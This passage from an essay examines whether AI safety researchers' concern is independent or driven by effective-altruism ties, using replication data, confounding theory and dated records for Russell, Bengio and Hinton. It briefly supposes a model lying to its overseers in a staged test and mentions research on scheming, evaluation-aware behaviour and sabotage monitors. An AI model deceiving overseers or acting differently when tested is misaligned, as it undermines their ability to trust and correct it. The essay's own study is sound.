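
| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% interval | A 50% chance becomes |
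|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.2 | 9.1–59.3 | 96% |
| Independence of authors | 6.3 | 4.1–9.8 | 86% |
| Independence of methods | 6.3 | 3.4–11.5 | 86% |
| Independence of references | 5.5 | 2.6–11.8 | 85% |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27–0.48 | 26% |

Most pairs of claims differ by less than the full range, so typical effects are smaller than these. When Danchev and colleagues put all the measures into one model, along with journal prominence and the variability of the experimental results, centralisation and support in the literature accounted for most of what the others had predicted. A claim with many papers was about 45 percent more likely to replicate if the papers came from a decentralised community. If they all came from a centralised community, the claim's predicted chance of replicating was close to that of a claim with a single paper, so the extra papers added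 little, much like the agreement of a guru's followers in Goldman's account.

The study has weaknesses that would also matter in any study modeled on it. The 2,493 claims are only 5 percent of the total, because most claims rest on one paper and so have no network to measure. The claims also share papers: 6,611 findings came from 1,282 articles, about five per article. An ordinary logistic regression treats the claims as independent, so the intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

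Danchev and colleagues found that, among well-supported claims, those first confirmed by overlapping authors later had more centralised communities. They suggest that close-knit groups discourage outsiders from working on a claim or reporting what they find. But claims were not assigned to communities at random, so outsiders may also have stayed away because a claim looked doubtful, in which case the centralisation would result from the claim's weakness rather than cause it.

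The L1000 experiments can be wrong, as Danchev and colleagues acknowledge. An effect that is real in one type of cell may vanish in an average over many. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that after repeating dozens of cancer experiments, the team had a definitive understanding of "precisely zero" of the original findings. A failed replication adds evidence but doesn't settle whether the original finding was true. Random errors in the outcome would usually make a real difference between communities look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

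### Which claims about AI have an outcome

A similar study is possible for AI safety claims that predict the result of an experiment other people can repeat, such as claims that a training method makes a model less likely to help with dangerous requests, that a monitoring system catches most sabotage attempts, or that models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Research on scheming would be a good place to start, given the doubts about its close-knit authorship.

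An analyst would write each claim as a directional statement, such as "method A lowers the rate of behaviour B", and collect every paper that tests it. The scores for authors, methods and references would need almost no change, with shared models and datasets counted as methods. The analyst could add a score for direct and indirect shared funders. A team with no stake in the results would then rerun the experiments on several models, including some newer than the papers. If claims from EA-linked groups failed more often than other claims of the same kind, critics would have much better evidence than a count of acknowledgements.

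AI safety may have too few claims for this kind of test. In the biomedical data, 89 percent of claims appeared in only one paper. If AI safety is similar, an analyst would need about 3,600 claims to find 400 that appeared in several papers, and the conference tracker contains only 2,328 safety papers. The analyst would have to include preprints or take more than one claim from many of the papers. Four hundred claims would be enough to detect a fairly large effect. If 45 percent of 200 claims from close-knit groups replicated, compared with 60 percent of 200 from scattered groups, the 15-point gap would have a standard error of about 5 points.

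Repeating an experiment can also confirm a result without confirming the researchers' interpretation of it. Suppose a model lies to its overseers in a staged scenario and does so again in every rerun. Researchers can still disagree about whether the model has a hidden goal or is playing a role that the scenario suggested. Some experiments cannot be repeated because companies withdraw old models or never release them.

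No experiment can show whether someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is right. If the century ends without a catastrophe, a person who gave it a 5 percent chance will have assigned 95 percent to what happened, and a person who gave it 20 percent will have assigned 80 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which is only weak evidence for the lower estimate. If there is a catastrophe, scoring the estimates will matter little. A warning that leads to effective precautions would be even harder to score.

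Near-term forecasts offer a partial substitute. Many people who estimate the risk of catastrophe also predict what AI systems will be able to do within a year or two. An analyst can score those predictions to see whether forecasters who write together or share a funder tend to miss in the same direction. With enough questions, the analyst could estimate the correlation ρ between their errors, which the formula for the effective number of opinions requires. That estimate would apply only to near-term forecasts. Two researchers' errors might have a correlation of 0.2 for next year's models but a much higher one for extinction, where no results come in to correct them.

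## Telling influence from recruitment and shared evidence

Suppose near-term forecasts did show a correlation between the errors of Ahmed and Costa, two of the invented researchers who wrote *Off-Switches for Software Agents*. The correlation would make their agreement weaker evidence, but it wouldn't show how they came to think alike. That could have happened in at least three ways, all of which would produce the same network.

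In a case of influence, a researcher's tie to effective altruism (EA) produces the concern about AI risk. Ahmed takes a fellowship that Open Philanthropy pays for, spends a summer among people who fear a catastrophe from AI, and comes to share their fear. In a case of recruitment, Ahmed is already worried and applies to the donor because few others pay for work on the problem. In a case of shared evidence, a striking new language model alarms Ahmed and also leads the donor to offer grants for studying it, so neither Ahmed's worry nor the grant causes the other. In all three cases, someone who looks at the records in 2026 finds a concerned researcher with an EA tie.

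### A hundred concerned researchers

Take again the invented corpus of 300 authors, of whom 100 are concerned researchers and 60 of those have EA ties.

| | EA tie | No EA tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not concerned | 30 | 170 | 200 |

A critic who reports only that 60 percent of concerned researchers have ties to effective altruism has not shown that concern and ties are associated. That also requires the rate among unconcerned researchers, in the bottom row. If 120 of the 200 unconcerned researchers had ties, the rate would be 60 percent in both groups, and there would be no association. If 170 had ties, concerned researchers would be less likely than unconcerned ones to have them. With 30, the rate among the unconcerned is 15 percent, so concern and ties are associated, which needs an explanation.

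Each history can produce exactly these four numbers. In the influence history, 90 authors acquire ties for reasons unrelated to their views, such as having an office near a fellowship programme. Of the 210 authors without ties, 40 (19 percent) become concerned. At that rate, about 17 of the 90 would have become concerned anyway, so the ties account for the other 43 concerned authors in that group.

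In a hypothetical case of recruitment, 100 authors become concerned about AI risk on their own. Donors and fellowship programmes then find and fund 60 of them, along with 30 people who don't share the concern, like the professors who treated FTX money as just another grant. These ties account for none of the concern, because they formed after it.

In the shared-cause case, a new language model startles some of the 120 authors who work closely with it, and 80 become concerned. A donor then offers grants for studying that model, and three-quarters of both the concerned and the unconcerned authors in this group accept, which gives 60 concerned and 30 unconcerned grantees. Among the other 180 authors, who can't get the grant, 20 become concerned for reasons of their own. The table is the same as before, and again the ties cause none of the concern.

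Dates can rule out influence for some people. Suppose 25 of the 60 had a tie before their first public statement of concern, 20 made the statement first, and 15 did both in the same year. For those 15, the order of the two events is unknown. A tie can't have started the concern of the 20 who spoke first, so at most 40 could have become concerned because of one.

The analyst can also estimate how many of the 25 would have become concerned without a tie. If we leave out the 15 undated cases, 55 authors had a tie while still unconcerned, and 25 of them (45 percent) later became concerned. Another 230 authors either had no tie when they became concerned or never had one, and 60 of them (26 percent) became concerned. At that rate, about 14 of the 55 would have become concerned anyway, leaving about 11 attributable to the ties. The estimate ranges from 8 to 22, depending on whether the tie or the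 concern came first in the undated cases.

That is much narrower than the snapshot's range of 0 to 43, but it assumes that authors with and without early ties were otherwise alike. A shared cause would break that assumption. If the same model triggered both the concern and the grant, in no particular order, you would expect about as many people to have the tie first as the concern first, and the actual counts, 25 and 20, are not far apart. Some of the 25 may also have worried privately for years before saying so, which would put them in the other group. A proper analysis would go year by year, because someone with a tie since 2015 has had longer to become concerned than someone who got one in 2024.

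### Shalizi and Thomas's result

The hardest assumption to check is that people with and without ties are otherwise alike. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask why Ian might jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey may have inspired him (influence), the two may have become friends through a shared love of jumping off bridges (recruitment), or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is safer than staying (a shared cause).

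The troublesome answer is a variant of recruitment. Ian and Joey met through a fondness for roller-coasters, which came from a taste for thrills that nobody measured, and the same taste makes them jump off bridges. For AI researchers, the hidden trait might be a willingness to take speculative arguments about the distant future seriously. Suppose that Ahmed and Costa have a tie, Costa voices concern in 2020 and Ahmed does so in 2022. Shalizi and Thomas's argument then runs in three steps:

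1. Costa's concern in 2020 is a clue that Costa has the trait, because the trait makes people more likely to worry.
2. The tie makes Costa's trait a clue to Ahmed's, because people with the trait tend to seek one another out.
3. Ahmed's trait helps predict whether Ahmed will be concerned in 2022.

Costa's earlier view therefore predicts Ahmed's later one, even if the two have never discussed AI risk.

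The tendency of similar researchers to form ties can have a large effect on the data. Suppose half of all researchers have a trait that makes them more likely to become concerned about AI risk. Of those with the trait, 80 percent become concerned, compared with 20 percent of the others. Nine in ten ties join two people of the same type, and Costa and Ahmed are tied. If Costa is concerned, there is an 80 percent chance that Costa has the trait, a 74 percent chance that Ahmed has it, and about a 64 percent chance that Ahmed becomes concerned. If Costa is not concerned, Ahmed's chance of becoming concerned is about 36 percent. Someone who saw this gap, with Costa's concern dated before Ahmed's, would probably call it influence, though the example contains none.

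Shalizi and Thomas show that an analyst can separate influence from homophily only by observing the parts of the trait that affect people's views, or the parts that affect whom they have ties with. Otherwise the data are compatible with influence and with its absence, however many researchers the analyst includes. Conditioning on people's earlier views or recorded characteristics doesn't solve the problem, and neither does adding a third person to the analysis, allowing ties and traits to change over time, or even assuming that all the relationships are linear.

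A later paper, *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), separates this problem from a related one, in which people with ties also share surroundings that affect them both. For example, a new model might arrive in one laboratory and alarm everyone there. According to the paper, researchers generally can't control for every source of homophily unless they have a lot of control over data collection and the resources to collect very detailed records of each person. Acknowledgements and author lists are far less detailed than that.

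One-way citations, as when Ahmed cites Costa but Costa never cites Ahmed, are doubtful evidence of influence. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used one-way ties in a 2007 study of whether obesity spreads between friends. They reasoned that if I name you as a friend and you don't name me, your weight should affect mine more than mine affects yours. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people with a hidden trait and no influence on one another, 5,000 times. The named friend's estimated effect should have been the larger one in about half the runs, but it was larger in roughly 77 percent, because people in the simulation tended to name friends with middling values of the trait. Researchers similarly tend to cite prominent people, who differ from those who cite them in many ways, so a similar asymmetry could appear without influence.

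The result also complicates the claim that the worry comes from expertise. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, people first choose by coin-flip, then repeatedly copy a random neighbour. Neighbours tend to share a fixed trait that has no effect on anyone's choice. After a while the trait predicts the choice anyway, because each choice has spread within clusters of similar people. In one run the association reversed direction. If people who train language models mostly talk to one another, worry could spread among them in this way and look like the result of knowing the models well. Confident dismissal could spread the same way in another part of the field.

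### Dated records for Russell, Bengio and Hinton

Russell, Bengio and Hinton are most often named as independent witnesses, and their public records are detailed enough to put some events in order. The table gives the earliest dates supported by grant pages, interviews and the researchers' own writing. A recorded lecture or a forgotten workshop could move any of these dates earlier.

| | Russell | Bengio | Hinton |
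|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement of concern | By May 2014, article with Stephen Hawking | 29 March 2023, pause letter | By May 2023, when he left Google |
| Tie to the EA circle | Advisory board of a Cambridge centre on existential risk, by May 2014 | Future of Life Institute conference, January 2017 | Extinction statement, 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy grant | August 2016 | May or July 2017 | Not established |
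| Own account of the change | Long interest; an idea for a solution in 2014 | Russell's book, then ChatGPT and GPT-4 | A model that explained a joke |

Russell asked about the consequences of advanced AI 18 years before effective altruism became organised, so its donors could not have paid him to. According to Chace, in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, the last chapter of Russell's 1994 textbook was titled "What if we succeed?" That title was not yet a warning, however, and his warning came in 2014, when Hawking, Russell and colleagues called on everyone to ask what they could do to avoid the risks of AI.

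Russell already had a tie to the circle by then. On 6 May 2014 the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) described him, Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark as advisers to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Centre had introduced Russell as an adviser together with the philosopher Peter Singer, whom it called a leading figure in effective altruism. The 2014 article itself names the Centre, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, Yudkowsky's MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. Russell's first clear warning and his first recorded tie therefore appear at almost the same time, and these records don't show which came first.

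The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its Open Philanthropy grant on 29 August 2016, 27 months after the article. The award was $5,555,550 over five years, though the term is two years in some secondary accounts. Before the grant, Russell had also drafted and been the first to sign a January 2015 open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial", according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). Open Philanthropy (2016) said he seemed more focused on reducing these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. The grant therefore can't have created his concern, and Open Philanthropy's stated reason for choosing him closely fits recruitment.

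Russell could still have taken ideas from the circle or its sources by reading. In December 2014 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported that he thought many arguments about AI risk unconvincing but found those of Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, more substantial. Bostrom also built on Omohundro's arguments. In Russell's best-known story about that period, told in *AI and Uncertainty*, a piece of choral music he heard on the Paris Metro in the winter of 2014 gave him the idea that AI should support such human moments. The story describes how he arrived at a solution, so it doesn't help to date when he began to worry.

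The Berkeley grant could have recruited Russell and influenced his students. Open Philanthropy wrote that it hoped the centre would lead more researchers to work on AI safety than otherwise would have. A student who joined because they were already worried about AI risk would have the same affiliation and acknowledgement on their papers as one who became worried there.

Bengio's dates fall in the opposite order. In January 2016, Knight asked him about the fear that AI could improve itself and escape control (*Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, 2016). Bengio answered that this wasn't how researchers build AI. He thought society should discuss the eventual consequences, but he worried more about misuse, such as military applications and manipulative advertising, than about computers taking over.

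A year later he attended the Future of Life Institute's Beneficial AI conference. He told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that the discussions of safe AI "left a strong impression on me", and praised Russell's presentation. He agreed with Conn's suggestion that he hadn't thought about AI safety quite as much before. He added that the conference had helped him with "doing this grant", probably the one that Open Philanthropy awarded his institute a few months later. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) dates the grant to July 2017, while Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* gives May. The grant was worth $2.4 million over four years, of which $1.6 million went to Bengio and his co-investigators.

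People close to the circle took some credit at the time for Bengio's change of mind. In the forum thread *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive" three years earlier and thought the conference had changed his mind. Another credited David Krueger, then Bengio's student, with making him more interested. But in a thread about Knight's interview, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a doctoral student in Bengio's lab had already written that Bengio "has moved on this issue" after several conversations. These are casual remarks from people who wanted him to change his mind, so they are better evidence that the conversations took place than that they persuaded him.

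Bengio is the best of the three cases for influence, because the circle reached him about six years before he signed the pause letter on 29 March 2023 (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). The long gap is a problem for that reading, though. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (12 August 2023), Bengio recalls evaluating a preprint of Russell's book, understanding the argument intellectually and still believing that AI research was on a good course. ChatGPT changed that within a month or two of its release, and GPT-4 added to the effect. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he writes that he probably wouldn't have signed the pause letter a year earlier. He also says he disagrees with much of the writing on "long-termism", the concern for the far future that many effective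 altruists share.

Most likely, Krueger, the conference and Russell's book gave Bengio the arguments, and ChatGPT made them seem urgent. If he needed both, the ties and ChatGPT each account for his concern, and there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. Recruitment also played a part, since Open Philanthropy reported "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and its own before it made the grant.

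The date of Bengio's concern also depends on what counts as concern. At the 2017 conference he signed a set of principles, one of which calls for highly autonomous AI systems to have goals that match human values. If that signature counts as a statement of concern, his concern and his first tie to the circle date from the same event, and the six-year gap disappears. If the Future of Life Institute doesn't count as part of the EA circle, as its director maintains, his first tie is the grant instead.

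Bengio's 2023 essay describes his change of mind at length but mentions neither the conference nor the grant, though it thanks Krueger in the acknowledgements. Nothing suggests that he meant to hide them, because both were already public. But someone who relied on the essay would miss the conference, which he said in January 2017 had impressed him. His memory of his earlier views is also imprecise. The essay gives his earlier forecast for human-level AI as "decades to centuries", whereas *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives it as 20 to 100 years.

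Hinton has few recorded ties to EA organisations by comparison. His account of the Google model that explained a joke mentions none. Signing the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement ties him loosely to Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of the Center's money, but the signature can't have caused the concern it expressed. Finding no ties before 2023 would be stronger evidence of independence after a systematic search of his grants, events and students. Ilya Sutskever, for instance, was his doctoral student and later co-founded OpenAI, a past Open Philanthropy grantee. That makes influence through Sutskever possible, but doesn't show that it was likely.

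The best evidence for a shared cause comes from *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023). On 25 July 2023, Bengio told the US Senate that recent advances had led many top researchers, "including us three" (Hinton, LeCun and himself), to revise their estimates of when AI would match human abilities. LeCun nevertheless remained a critic of the alarm. If Bengio describes LeCun's view correctly, the new models may have been enough to change expert opinion about timing but not enough to produce fear. A hidden trait, an argument or a friend's influence could explain why some researchers became alarmed and others did not.

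Hinton and Bengio also influenced each other to some degree. Bengio's essay credits Hinton's May 2023 talk in Cambridge for its explanation of why digital minds would have advantages over biological ones. Bengio had already signed the pause letter by then, so the talk could have strengthened his concern but not started it. A newsletter article, *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, describes Bengio as following Hinton in expressing concern publicly, because it dates Bengio's public concern from a later BBC interview.

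Bengio, Hinton and Russell became co-authors in 2024 through the Science article "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Neurotree, a database of academic family trees, lists the article among Russell's publications in its entry *Stuart J. Russell*. A co-authorship network drawn today would link all three to one another. An analyst who ignored dates could present those links as proof that their opinions were never independent, even though each had voiced his concern before the paper existed.

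### Designs that would do better

The most practical improvement is to match concerned researchers with unconcerned ones, as in the test of co-authorship ties, but also by type of employer, and then look for any kind of EA tie that predates the concerned person's first statement. Suppose that among 100 such pairs, only the concerned member had an earlier EA tie in 30 pairs, and only the unconcerned member had one in 12. The other 58 pairs give no information, because both members had ties or neither did. If ties and concern were unrelated, the 42 informative pairs would split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

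A hidden trait could still explain most of the pattern. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an instant-messaging network on 46 characteristics to examine how an online service spread among them. They note that an unrecorded trait could have led people both to befriend one another and to adopt the service. In the AI example, a trait that doubled the concerned member's odds of having the tie would produce 28 of the 42 pairs without any influence, almost as many as the 30 observed. An analyst should report this calculation alongside the result, so that readers can judge whether such a trait is plausible. Most people would probably find it plausible that an interest in speculative arguments doubles someone's odds of a tie to effective altruism.

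Future co-authors can help check whether a shared trait explains why colleagues hold similar views. Shalizi and Thomas describe a method that adds a third person who is similar to the person being studied but can't have influenced them. Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis used it to study widowhood, by comparing the effects on men of a wife's death and an ex-wife's death. For AI, the analyst could take people who became concerned in 2023 and compare their past co-authors with the people they first wrote with in 2024 or later. Suppose 50 percent of the past co-authors had voiced concern by 2022, compared with 35 percent of the later ones. Joint work in 2024 can't have influenced anyone in 2023, so the 35 percent reflects attraction between similar people, and the extra 15 points could be influence.

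This method can underestimate influence, because future co-authors may have met the researcher years before they wrote together, and people who have just become worried are likely to seek out worried colleagues. Both problems inflate the 35 percent. A gap that remained would therefore be fairly good evidence of influence, but finding no gap would be only weak evidence against it.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 was close to a natural experiment, because the cryptocurrency exchange behind it failed for reasons unrelated to AI or to the grantees' beliefs. If funding sustains researchers' concern about AI risk, those who lost an FTX grant should have moved away from the subject more than similar researchers whose donors kept funding them. An analyst could measure this with a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose that 60 percent of the papers by researchers who lost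 funding discussed catastrophic risk before the collapse and 50 percent did so two years later, while the share among the others rose from 60 to 65 percent. The estimated effect of losing the funding would be −15 percentage points.

ChatGPT came out in the same month, and the comparison group removes its effect only if it affected both groups equally. It may not have, because people who had lost their income may have responded by taking jobs at AI companies. Other donors may also have replaced some of the lost grants, which would hide an effect. The scandal gave people a reason to distance themselves from effective altruism whatever they thought about AI, so a researcher might drop the movement's vocabulary and still be worried about AI. The sample would also be small. With 50 researchers in each group and shares near one half, the standard error of a single gap between the groups is 10 percentage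 points, so an effect of 15 points could easily be chance.

Most importantly, the collapse of FTX tests whether money keeps people concerned about AI risk, but the dispute is mainly about how they became concerned. Someone whom a summer fellowship had convinced by 2021 might stay convinced after the money stopped. If FTX grantees kept their views, that would count against the claim that they were saying what donors wanted to hear, but not against the claim that the circle had persuaded them.

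Fellowship admissions would test persuasion more directly. MATS rejects most applicants, and those who just missed a place should resemble those who just got one, including in unrecorded traits. If MATS kept its admission scores, an analyst could compare the two groups' views five years later. Admitting borderline applicants by lottery would be better still. But nearly all applicants already have some interest in AI risk, so the comparison could miss the influence that led them to apply. Rejected applicants may also join another programme with the same donors, and the study would need the cooperation of an organisation with a stake in the answer.

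Interviews combined with records would suit senior researchers, who are too few and too unusual for matching. The interviewer would ask about each item on a dated list of the person's grants, conferences, students and early statements. If shown the 2017 interview, Bengio might say that the conference prepared him for 2023, or that he had forgotten about it by 2019. Either answer would add to the evidence from his essay and the grant page. Interviewers should put the same questions to researchers who had similar ties and never became concerned, since a conference that impressed Bengio may have had little effect on most of its other guests.

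The main weakness of interviews is that people are poor judges of what changed their minds. Most scientists would rather credit an experiment than a friend or a funder, and everyone interviewed would know how critics might use the answer. A yearly survey that began with new doctoral students would depend much less on memory, because it would record their views before most of them had any ties. But it would take five or ten years to produce useful results, and it would come too late to record the early views of the people who signed the open letters.
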